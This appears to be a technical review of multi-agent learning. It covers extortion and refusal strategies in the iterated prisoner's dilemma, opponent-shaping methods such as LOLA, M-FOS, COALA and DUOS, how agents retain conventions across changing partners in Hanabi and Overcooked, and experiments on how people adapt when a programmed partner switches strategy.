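Slower forgiveness makes it less profitable to provoke retaliation, but it can also let accidental defections end cooperation permanently. Suppose a tit-for-tat partner defects by mistake twice in a row, and the agent retaliates. If the agent forgives after one cooperation, the pair soon returns to mutual cooperation. If the agent requires two cooperations, the partner cooperates once, then copies the agent's retaliation and never cooperates again, so both earn 1 per round instead of 3. With a 5% error rate, two mistakes in a row happen about once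 every 420 rounds.

An agent can also refuse unequal terms. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, identify "unbending" policies that make a fair split the extortioner's most profitable choice. One has cooperation probabilities of 1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 after mutual cooperation, being exploited, exploiting and mutual defection. By the same reasoning as for extortion, it enforces s_A − 3 = 2(s_E − 3). Combining this with the extortioner's own rule gives the following payoffs:

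| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner, agent always cooperates | Agent, always cooperates | Extortioner, agent refuses | Agent, refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.54 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 1.40 |

An extortioner that adapts will lower χ towards 1. If the extortioner's policy is fixed, the agent gives up about 0.5 a round at χ = 3 and gets nothing in return. The agent also loses twice as much as an honest partner when mistakes disrupt cooperation, so if the partner's average falls from 3 to 2.9, the agent's falls from 3 to 2.8. Against a constant defector, the agent earns 0.78 a round instead of 1.

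People often refuse to give in to extortion even when refusing costs them money. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a fixed program without being told what they were playing. The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortionate programs and 67.7% with generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Against the strongest extortioner, a student who cooperated 10% less lost about 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents.

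*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reported the opposite ranking. An earlier version, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), suggested that the students may have had too little opportunity to learn that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues had considered this explanation, but pointed out that students learned to cooperate with generous programs that were equally complex and offered similar incentives. Limited opportunity to learn and refusal to be extorted may both matter, so refusal may be a less reliable defense in longer interactions.

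Refusal works best if the agent can commit to it before the extortioner commits to its demand. If both commit to extortion, each earns a payoff of 1. Commitment also prevents an agent from responding when an honest partner's needs or abilities change, and it is hard to know which policy to commit to. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across different settings (*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, 2024).

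Finally, an agent can limit how much it learns from any one partner. Suppose it hunts stag with each of ten partners and bases a single policy on their average behavior, so each partner counts for 10%. If nine hunt stag 90% of the time, the tenth can't lower the average below 81%. Hare becomes the better choice only below 40%, so the tenth partner can't manipulate the agent into abandoning stag with everyone else. But if that partner is honest and can now only hunt hare, the agent will keep hunting stag with it and earn 0 a round instead of 2. Keeping a separate policy for each partner would avoid this loss, but the agent would then have to learn about every new partner from scratch, and each partner could still manipulate the policy used with it.

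## How mutual influence between learning agents can produce cooperation

The language-model shaper described above exploited a learner that ignored its own influence. If both agents choose actions to influence how the other learns, they can end up cooperating, even though each still maximizes only its own reward. Most of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma and from pairs of agents trained by the same method.

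### Learning through the partner's next update

An independent learner improves its policy as if its partner's policy will stay the same. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed LOLA, a method in which an agent maximizes the return it will get after its partner's next learning step.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the policy parameters of the agent and its partner, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which means that it takes a gradient step to raise its own return:

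Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂

Here η is the partner's step size, and ∇₂ is the slope with respect to the partner's parameters. The agent maximizes V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂). If the partner's step is small, this gives the first-order LOLA update, with δ as the agent's own step size:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

- The term δ∇₁V₁ is the step that an independent learner would take.
- ∇₂V₁ measures how the agent's return changes with the partner's policy.
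- ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy would alter the partner's learning step.

Together, the last two factors favor changes that lead the partner to learn something useful to the agent. An agent that only predicted its partner's next policy and responded to it would miss this effect, because it would treat the predicted policy as fixed.

Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects. The partner cooperates with probability y in every round, and all three probabilities start at 0.5. The table shows how an independent learner and a LOLA agent would change p and q over a long game with η = 0.1.

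| | Slope for p | Slope for q |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Correction for the partner's learning | 3.5 × 3 × 0.1 = +1.05 | 3.5 × (−4) × 0.1 = −1.40 |
| LOLA | +0.30 | −2.15 |

The independent learner learns to cooperate less after either action, because cooperating always lowers its payoff when y is fixed. The partner's slope is −1.5, so it learns to defect too. The LOLA agent takes into account that raising p by a small amount adds three times that amount to the partner's slope, while raising q by the same amount subtracts four times that amount. Each unit of y adds 3.5 to the agent's payoff. The agent therefore learns to reward cooperation and punish defection, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. If the partner learned more slowly, with η below about 0.07, the correction would be too small to raise p.

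Foerster and colleagues tested both kinds of learner in a game where each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector received 0 and the other player −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended with an average of −1.98 a round, and pairs of LOLA agents with −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for the naive learners. Dharna and colleagues recount that the rediscovery of tit-for-tat surprised the researchers. An agent earned more by using LOLA than by learning naively, whichever of the two methods its partner used.

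### What LOLA must know about the partner

LOLA's update requires the partner's policy parameters, payoffs, learning rule and step size. An agent rarely has all of this information, especially when their interests conflict. Foerster and colleagues therefore also tested a version that estimates the partner's policy from its actions, but this version still assumes that the partner is a naive learner with known payoffs.

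"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) tests agents in the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but the partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's color. Naive learners collected coins regardless of color. LOLA agents chose their own color about 80% of the time when they could read each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to estimate them.

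The assumption of a naive partner causes a different problem when two LOLA agents meet, because neither is naive. Each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return, which *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant" behavior. This can be disastrous in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each gains a little by going straight if the other swerves. Lu, Willi and colleagues tested LOLA on this game in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), with a payoff of −100 each for a crash. Going straight worked well against naive learners, who swerved, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 against each other.

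### Treating many updates as one long game

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. M-FOS, proposed by Lu and colleagues, treats a long series of the partner's updates as a single game. In each move of this larger game, M-FOS chooses a policy for a whole episode of the prisoner's dilemma, and the partner then updates its own policy. M-FOS is trained to maximize its total return over 100 such episodes, so it can accept a loss early on if that teaches the partner a policy that gives M-FOS higher returns later.

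M-FOS needs no formula for the partner's learning rule because it can learn from experience how the partner reacts. But in the prisoner's dilemma, it had direct access to the partner's policy. The table gives average payoffs from Lu and colleagues' tournament, which used the same payoff matrix as the LOLA experiments.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
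| Naive learner | Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then alternated between defection and a policy close to extortion. The naive learner earned less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. M-FOS also exploited LOLA, although Foerster and colleagues had found no gain from trying to do so with a more elaborate version of LOLA's gradient method. But this depended on how Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS. The version that exploited LOLA in the table was trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful policies. The version trained with PPO, which produced the table's other M-FOS results, reached almost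 mutual cooperation with LOLA, earning −1.03 against LOLA's −1.02.

Two M-FOS agents cooperated only after a training schedule in which each began by playing only naive learners, then gradually played the other M-FOS agent more often until it played nobody else. Lu and colleagues introduced the schedule because training the two agents directly against each other was unstable and depended heavily on their starting policies.

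### Fast learners and slow learners

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* explains why that schedule works. Its method, COALA, uses a single recurrent network whose memory spans many episodes, so it can detect its partner's learning. A naive learner updates its weights after every batch of episodes, while a COALA agent updates only after a long series of batches. The partner's learning therefore becomes a stable part of the game, which the COALA agent can learn to influence.

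If a naive learner averages its experience over 100 parallel games, another agent's action in one game has only about a hundredth of the influence on the learner's next update, but that update affects all 100 games that follow. COALA therefore credits each action with later rewards from every parallel game. When the same network was trained with the M-FOS rule, which gives too much weight to rewards in the current episode, the whole group learned to defect.

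The paper also reports what happens in different groups, based on a simpler version of the prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients:

- A learning-aware agent paired with naive learners learned to extort them, even if it had started by always defecting.
- Two agents that had learned extortion in this way became cooperative when they then trained against each other.
- A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, but a group of only learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection.

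The group made up only of learning-aware agents failed to cooperate because no agent could watch another learn within the long game, so none could discover that conditional cooperation changes a partner's behavior. When naive learners are present, the learning-aware agents can see this influence and have a reason to stop always defecting. Playing other learning-aware agents then makes extortion less rewarding.

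This account also explains when LOLA cooperates. With few look-ahead steps, the imagined naive partner stays close to the real LOLA partner, so the agent both shapes a learner and responds to another shaper. With many steps, the imagined partner moves too far from the real one, and only the incentive to extort remains. In the experiments, LOLA agents that looked many steps ahead earned little with each other because both attempted extortion. A policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps, then frozen and paired with a new naive learner, extorted that learner.

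### One network in both roles

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed the division into naive and learning-aware agents. They argue that a network with memory can fill both roles because it adapts to its partner quickly within an episode, while its weights change slowly across episodes. They tested this in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, adding 2 to each of the LOLA payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1 each and mutual defection pays 0.

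Each learning agent played half of its episodes with another learning agent and half with a partner that followed a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy responded only to the previous round, and its five probabilities of cooperating were chosen at random. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to infer this from the partner's actions.

On average across ten random seeds, agents trained with either A2C or predictive policy improvement (PPI) learned to cooperate with each other. A2C is a standard actor-critic algorithm. PPI trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. The agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds, then makes actions with better simulated results more likely.

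They probably did not pick this up from the fixed strategies, which seldom reward cooperation. Over a long game with these payoffs, constant cooperation earns more than constant defection against only about 7% of such random strategies. Weis and colleagues tested their own explanation in three steps:

1. They trained a PPI agent only with random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner and move towards the best response within an episode.
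2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using its tendency to adapt to push it into cooperating on unequal terms.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each made the other more cooperative within episodes, and the weight updates then reinforced this until both cooperated.

The third step is consistent with the earlier finding that two committed extortioners both end up with the payoff for mutual defection, because these agents kept learning. In the earlier example with an extortion factor of 3, a player facing an extortioner earns 1 a round by extorting in return and 1.91 by always cooperating. Each learner therefore has a reason to cooperate more, and by still making its cooperation depend on its partner's, it gives its partner the same reason. This makes the result plausible, but the evidence that both agents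 reach fair cooperation, instead of one giving in, comes from experiments.

### When the agents returned to defection

Weis and colleagues also removed parts of the training to see which were necessary. In one test, they gave each agent its partner's exact probabilities if the partner was a fixed strategy, and a blank label if it was another learner. The agents learned to defect against each other. With these labels, a network can keep one policy for learners and others for fixed strategies, so it no longer needs to adapt to a learner as if it could be any partner, which is the behavior an extortioner could influence.

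The other test removed the fixed strategies and trained each agent only with another learner, which also led to mutual defection. For PPI, the test also replaced the initial training data with games of random actions, so either change could explain the defection. A2C has no such initial training, so its return to defection is clearer evidence that varied partners matter.

Together, the tests support the claim that agents need both varied partners and uncertainty about who they are playing, but they do not show that varied partners are enough. In the step-by-step experiment, A2C extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

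### Limits of the argument

The agents get some experience of gradual change because their learning partners adapt, but the fixed strategies in the training pool never switch during an episode. The study does not test what happens if a partner is suddenly replaced in round 50. The recurrent agents in shared-reward games showed that a network may identify its first partner quickly but take much longer to recognize the next.

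All the study's experiments also use one game with a known last round, which, as explained earlier, can undermine cooperation in every round. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as long enough to approximate an endless game for the small networks they used, but a more capable network might learn to exploit the ending.

Even when two shapers cooperate with each other, an agent that only adapts has no protection from either. In the second step of the experiment, the PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 a round from its frozen partner, slightly less than mutual cooperation would have yielded, but the A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 a round from its frozen partner.

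Lee, Wang and colleagues found the same contrast in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (November 2026). Their method, DUOS, learns a rule for updating an agent's policy from its own experience and payoffs, without access to its partner's parameters, payoffs or learning rule. They trained the rule mainly against copies of itself and naive learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies ended up cooperating in 99.8% of rounds. With a naive learner, DUOS cooperated in only 16.4% of the final rounds, while the learner cooperated in 92.9%. At the payoffs they used, shown in this report's first table, the learner was earning about 0.6 a round and DUOS about 4.4. The learner would have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting.

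DUOS got the naive learner to cooperate by changing its own policy as the learner changed. When Lee and colleagues reran the games and had DUOS use its final policy from the first match onwards, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

Their tournament also shows that two shapers do not automatically cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners scored slightly lower with each other than two naive learners did, while those trained with the gradual schedule cooperated almost fully from the first match. Extortion therefore turns into cooperation only if the agents keep learning from each other. If two developers train shapers separately and then freeze their weights, the result may be mutual extortion.

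Shapers trained by different methods can clash too. In Chicken, M-FOS and the similar method SHAPER both drove straight. DUOS, using the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, did not yield to them, so most of its games against them ended in crashes.

### Larger games and other ways to influence a partner

Evidence from larger social dilemmas is more limited. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* tested COALA in CleanUp-lite, the two-player game in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. Players can also zap each other, which freezes the victim for a few steps. COALA agents that had trained in a mixed group zapped each other less and shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained by earlier methods. When paired with naive learners, COALA agents left more of the cleaning to them. The naive learners still earned more than they did with the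 other shapers, because there was less zapping and there were more apples for both players. COALA agents therefore exploited naive learners by sharing a larger total unequally, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma M-FOS and DUOS left learners worse off than constant defection would have.

DUOS did not learn to shape its partner in the Coin Game. Its rule could only shrink or reverse an ordinary policy-gradient step, and the learned rule left the step almost unchanged. DUOS came third of five methods, behind SHAPER and M-FOS. Lee and colleagues leave the larger games Harvest and Cleanup to future work.

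Advantage Alignment, another shaping method, is designed for more than two agents. It changes how an agent values each action by adding a term for every partner:

(the agent's accumulated past advantage) × (the partner's current advantage)

An advantage is how much better an action turns out than the agent's average in that situation. Advantage Alignment favors actions that help the partner when the interaction has gone better than expected for the agent, and actions that hurt the partner when it has gone worse. This resembles a graded form of tit-for-tat. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses the method to study investment policy and describes it as suitable for complex games with limited observation. However, Lee and colleagues excluded it from their tournament because it failed their reproduction checks.

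An agent can also try to shape its partner's beliefs rather than its partner's parameter updates. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) reports that this can improve behavior in controlled games where players' interests partly conflict. In richer games with hidden roles, the results were sensitive to the accuracy of the agent's value estimates and the strength of the shaping term.

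An agent can use reciprocity to influence a learner without modeling how the learner updates its policy. Morri and colleagues' agent, which defects for a fixed period when its partner cooperates too little, also worked in the Traveler's Dilemma. In this game, two players each name a number from 2 to 10, and slightly undercutting the other player earns more than matching a high number. Two PPO learners together earned 14 out of a possible 20. A PPO learner and the reciprocating agent together earned 19.3 if the agent had learned its cooperative and punishing policies beforehand, but only 16.8 if it had to learn them during play.

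## Keeping old conventions while partners come and go

An agent that learns to cooperate with one partner learns conventions that suit that partner. If others replace that partner, the agent has to learn their conventions too, and it can forget the first ones as it does. Nearly all research on this problem uses games with a shared reward.

### Conventions and forgetting

Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each steps to its left or its right. They pass only if both step left or both step right.

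| | Partner steps left | Partner steps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Step left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Step right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Either side works equally well, but once two robots have settled on one, neither gains by changing. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) follow the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. They distinguish conventions from behavior that the rules of a task would produce in any pair. The robot that reached for a parcel at one particular moment had learned a convention about timing.

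Suppose an agent steps left with probability p. It trains with partner A, which always steps left, until p is 0.95. It then trains with partner B, which always steps right, until p is 0.05. If A returns, the agent's average reward with A has fallen from 0.95 to 0.05. Researchers call this drop "forgetting" and measure it as earlier performance minus later performance with the same partner, which is 0.90 here.

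An agent that kept p at 0.95 would forget nothing but would earn only 0.05 with B. The agent earns p with A and 1 − p with B, so its average across the two is 0.5 whatever the value of p. It could do better by copying its partner's last step, which works with both after one round. But in larger games, a convention covers many situations, and an agent may need a long time to work it out.

With several partners, Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, average the loss over all the earlier ones:

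F_t = [1/(t − 1)] Σ_j [max_l a_{l,j} − a_{t,j}]

Here a_{l,j} is the agent's score with partner j after training with partner l. The sum runs over the partners before t, and the maximum is the best score before training with t. An agent that never learned much has little to forget, so a low F_t is a good result only if the average score is also good.

### Lifelong Hanabi

Nekoei and colleagues built the first benchmark dedicated to this problem. It uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each color, from 1 to 5, and can score at most 25 points. A player can spend a hint to point out all of the partner's cards of one color or number. Hints are limited, and a third misplayed card ends the game.

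Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal meaning. Shih and colleagues describe one group of trained agents that used a hint about red or yellow to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often cards should fail if hints carried only their literal meaning. In games between people on an online platform, the actual failure rate was 26 percentage points lower. Conventions are a likely reason, although a partner who simply tends to point out playable cards would also lower the rate.

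The benchmark, Lifelong Hanabi, has three phases:

1. More than 100 agents learn the game by playing with copies of themselves. They use different training methods and network designs, so they develop different conventions.
2. One of these agents becomes the learner and trains with five others in turn, whose policies stay fixed. At intervals, it plays test games with all five.
3. The learner plays with agents it has never trained with.

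The simplest method, fine-tuning, continues training with each new partner. Experience replay mixes stored games with earlier partners into every update. A-GEM uses stored games to remove the part of an update that would make play with earlier partners worse. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that mattered for play with earlier partners. For comparison, another learner trained with all five partners at once.

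The table gives results for the harder set of partners, with scores divided by 25. Adam and SGD are two standard procedures for updating a network's weights.

| Method | Average score, Adam | Forgetting, Adam | Average score, SGD | Forgetting, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| A-GEM | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Experience replay | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
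| Online EWC | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| All partners at once | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Under fine-tuning, switching from Adam to SGD reduced forgetting more than any of the special methods did with Adam. But with SGD, the learner reached only 0.50 even when it trained with all its partners at once, so it probably forgot less because it had learned little. The best sequential method, online EWC with Adam, averaged about 14 points out of 25, compared with 17.5 for training with all partners at once.

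A few updates with each partner before the test recovered some of the lost performance, raising the average score for fine-tuning with Adam from 0.39 to 0.52.

Training with a sequence of partners also helped learners cooperate with unfamiliar agents. One learner using experience replay raised its average score with 20 unfamiliar agents from 8.2 to 16.3 points, while its score with copies of itself fell by 3 points to 20.9. Training too long with one partner seemed to undo some of this benefit, since scores with partners later in the sequence rose when the learner began training with a new partner, then fell as that training continued.

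Keeping a convention is valuable partly because learning an unfamiliar one can take a long time. In *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested agents trained by off-belief learning, a leading method for cooperating with independently trained partners. These agents needed millions of interactions to adapt to partners trained by other methods. Simple independent Q-learners adapted to most of these partners just as quickly.

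### Eight partners in Overcooked

In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in four Overcooked kitchens. Their agent trained with eight frozen partners in a fixed order, for 100 million steps each. The first three had learned to work well with copies of themselves but worked badly with one another. The next five were a planner that imitated human play, a partner that handled only onions, one that handled only plates, one that acted at random and one that stayed still.

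The researchers compared fine-tuning with two methods that protect weights. Online EWC adds a penalty to the training objective:

(λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i is a weight in the network, θ_i* is its value after training with the previous partner, F_i is its estimated importance with earlier partners, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Older partners count for less as new ones arrive. The other method, online MAS, measures a weight's importance by how strongly it affects the network's output.

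Tomilin and colleagues tested each method with a single output head (the last part of the network, which chooses the action) and with a separate head for each partner. Fine-tuning caused sharp forgetting whenever a new partner arrived. Both weight-protecting methods scored higher and retained much more, especially in a kitchen called Coordination Ring, where the fine-tuned agent ended up delivering almost no soup. Separate heads improved score and retention for these two methods, most clearly in the harder kitchens, but fine-tuning did as well or better with a single head.

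This probably happens because all the heads share underlying layers. Fine-tuning changes those layers for each new partner, so an old head receives inputs it wasn't trained on. In Coordination Ring, all three methods reached similar peak scores while training with each partner, so they differed mainly in how well they kept old conventions.

The experiment used only one order of partners, with the least cooperative ones last, so it doesn't show how much the order mattered. MEAL's standard setup also gives the network the current task's identity, so the agent doesn't have to recognize a returning partner.

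Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, did not give their agents this help. Their method, Macop, tries every head with an unknown partner for a few episodes and keeps the one that gets the highest reward. Across eight scenarios, Macop scored 60% more on average than fine-tuning, but the advantage disappeared when it picked a head at random.

Macop also limits the number of heads by keeping a new one only if it clearly outperforms the existing ones with the new partner. In one hunting game, ten heads were enough for 28 groups of teammates. In a navigation game, learning new partners raised Macop's average return with earlier partners by 0.04, but lowered it by 0.16 for a replay method, 0.20 for EWC and 0.31 for fine-tuning.

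Protecting weights can eventually prevent an agent from learning. In a MEAL experiment that changed the kitchen instead of the partner, the original EWC and online EWC scored about the same over ten kitchens (1.60 and 1.55), but over 100 kitchens the original scored 0.23 and the online version 1.45. The original adds a permanent penalty for every kitchen, and these accumulate until the shared layers can hardly change. A sequence of eight partners may be too short to reveal this problem.

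Two agents can also maintain their score while losing a convention. Tomilin and colleagues used the difference between two agents' behavior to measure how they divided roles as they learned a series of kitchens together. In the easiest kitchens, online EWC had a forgetting score of 0.06 for soup deliveries but 0.28 for the division of roles. The pair could still deliver soup because both agents had changed together, but a partner returning from an earlier kitchen might expect the old roles.

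### Continual learning methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods mostly deal with changing tasks rather than changing conventions. In *From General Relation Patterns to Task-Specific Decision-Making in Continual Multi-Agent Coordination* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), one network learns to generate the decision-making layers of another for each task. A penalty discourages changes to the layers generated for earlier tasks. The tasks differ in the number of agents and other entities.

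*Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces COMAD, a method that learns from recorded play and adds a new head when a task's situations look unfamiliar. If they resemble those of an earlier task, COMAD reuses and retrains the old head. This could cause trouble with conventions. In the corridor, partners A and B create the same situation and differ only in how they respond, so COMAD could retrain A's head for B. Macop would detect the difference because it compares rewards.

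### Teams whose members vary

Retaining cooperation can be harder in larger teams. When Tomilin and colleagues trained teams on a series of medium-difficulty kitchens with online EWC, forgetting was 0.06 with two agents and 0.82 with four. The number of agents stayed the same throughout each series.

*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) studies teams whose composition varies. At the start of each episode, a random draw decides how many of the M team members come from a controlled group, which the designer trains, and how many come from outside it. For example, a warehouse might assign three robots to lift a box, one or two of them from another company.

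Training a single agent to work with strangers and then copying it isn't enough. Suppose three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one chooses 1. Outsiders choose 1 with probability 1/3. With two outsiders, a single controlled agent wins 4/9 of the time whatever it does, so training can't improve it. If two copies of this agent join one outsider, their best win rate is also 4/9, reached when each chooses 1 with probability 1/3. But if one controlled agent always chooses 1 and the other always chooses 0, the team wins whenever the outsider chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

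Wang and colleagues propose POAM, a method that summarizes what each controlled agent has observed of its teammates and bases the agent's actions on that summary. They compared it with a version without the summary in five tasks, a pursuit game and four tasks based on the combat game StarCraft II. POAM reached a higher final return in three of them. Both versions did worse with unfamiliar teammates, but POAM kept a clear advantage in the same three tasks.

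These experiments don't measure forgetting, because the training teams come from the same pool throughout and the agent keeps meeting its old teammates, as in the Hanabi comparison where the learner trained with everyone at once. Team membership also stays fixed within an episode. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise draws the team at the beginning of each interaction.

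### When the population's convention shifts

Remembering an old convention helps with returning partners but can hurt with new ones. Suppose that at first 90% of the robots entering service in the corridor step left, and that this share falls by 10 percentage points a month until it reaches 10% after eight months. Each robot keeps the side it started with. By then, half of the agent's meetings are with robots it has known from the beginning, and half are with newcomers. Each meeting lasts one round.

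| Agent's policy | Returning robots | Newcomers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always step left | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Always step right | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left with returning robots, right with newcomers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Each returning robot's own side, right with newcomers | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

An agent that switches from always stepping left to always stepping right has a forgetting score of 0.80 with the returning robots. An agent that keeps stepping left has a forgetting score of 0, but both agents now earn 0.50. A benchmark that tests agents only with earlier partners would give the better score to the agent that never adjusted.

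The best policy keeps a memory of each partner and a separate expectation about strangers. *From partners to populations* (2021) proposes a model of human communication with this structure. In the model, people learn how each partner uses words, which also shapes what they expect from new partners.

Memories of individual partners can become outdated too. If each returning robot has a 10% chance per month of permanently changing sides, the chance that it still uses its old side is 53% after six months and 48% after seven. From the seventh month on, the agent should expect the opposite of what it remembers. Online EWC also lets old knowledge fade, but the fading depends on how many partners have come since, not on how likely the old convention is to have changed.

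Memory also affects whether a population's convention shifts. In the model in *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018), agents gain so much experience with a word that they almost never change it, but occasionally replacing an agent with a new one makes change possible. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), longer memory slowed the adoption of a new convention. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), groups of language-model agents generally kept a convention until a committed minority using another one reached a critical size, and then the whole group switched. These studies examine change in populations and don't test whether one agent can serve old and new partners at once.

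No published experiment appears to have tested a learning agent with partners that come and go and also change their policies during interaction. Lifelong Hanabi and MEAL both use partners with fixed policies and switch abruptly from one to the next. Nekoei and colleagues tried learning partners in Lifelong Hanabi in preliminary work and found this "extremely difficult for current methods".

There also appears to be no direct test of forgetting across a sequence of partners in a social dilemma, where the usual measure could be misleading. Suppose an agent earns 3 a round by cooperating with an unconditional cooperator, then learns to defect while playing with others. When the first partner returns, the agent defects and earns 5, so its forgetting score is 3 − 5 = −2, which counts as an improvement even though the agent has stopped cooperating. A partner may also benefit if the agent forgets,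 since it could defect, leave, and exploit the agent again after the agent has forgotten what it learned.

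## How people respond when a partner changes strategy

People also adapt to partners that change, but researchers can't directly observe a person's detection threshold or policy library. They usually have participants play with a programmed partner, change the program at a known moment, and infer from the participants' later choices how they adapted.

### A partner that alternates between helping and opposing

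In *Neurocomputational mechanisms involved in adaptation to fluctuating intentions of others* (Philippe, Janet and colleagues, 2024), 31 people played 163 rounds of a card game in a brain scanner. In each round, participants chose a red or a black card and won 10 euro cents if the other player chose the same color. The other player was an algorithm, but participants thought it was a person. It chose at random for five rounds, then alternated without notice between opposing them for 13 rounds and helping them for 10.

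The algorithm used a participant's last two choices and outcomes to estimate the probability p that the next choice would be red. It then chose red with probability p when helping and 1 − p when opposing. If the estimate is accurate, the participant wins with probability p² + (1 − p)² when helped and 2p(1 − p) when opposed. With p at 0.7, the win rates are 58% and 42%. With p at 0.5, both are 50%, so a participant who chooses at random can't tell a helper from an opponent. Participants have to be somewhat predictable to tell the two apart, and an opponent can exploit that predictability.

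Participants won 60% of the helping rounds and 44% of the opposing ones. Someone who knew each round's type could have won nearly all the helping rounds by sticking to one color, and half the opposing rounds by choosing at random. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* notes that people are poor at behaving randomly, which is why they commonly win less than half the time in such games. Success rates did not improve from earlier to later blocks, so participants apparently never learned the schedule.

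Wins alone were weak evidence of a switch. An observer who knew both win rates would need about 57 rounds to reach odds of 19 to 1, and no block lasted more than 13. The partner's reaction to the previous result was more informative, because a partner who wants to match should keep a color that has just worked and drop one that has not. When the partner, an algorithm, had done this in the latest round, participants were 5 percentage points more likely to repeat their own last choice. The same signal from one round earlier had a similar effect, but the signal from three rounds back had no clear effect. (A figure caption gives p = 0.20 for the latest round, but the reported test statistic matches the p = 0.021 in the text.) Winning the last round had a larger effect, of 16 percentage points.

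### Two experts running in parallel

The model that best explained these choices combines a cooperative and a competitive "expert", each of which assumes that the partner has a particular goal. It works as follows:

1. Each expert calculates a value V for choosing red, which is positive if it favors red and negative if it favors black. Both learn from wins and losses, and both allow for the participant's influence on the partner. The cooperative expert assumes that choosing red makes the partner more likely to choose red, and the competitive expert assumes the opposite.
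2. A controller compares how strongly the experts prefer one card to the other: Δ = |V_coop| − |V_comp|. Philippe and colleagues call the strength of each preference its reliability.
3. The controller turns Δ into a probability that the partner is cooperating. Leaving out any scaling, this is P = 1/(1 + e^−(Δ − δ)), where δ is the participant's general tendency to suspect competition.
4. The participant's choice depends on the weighted value V = P·V_coop + (1 − P)·V_comp.
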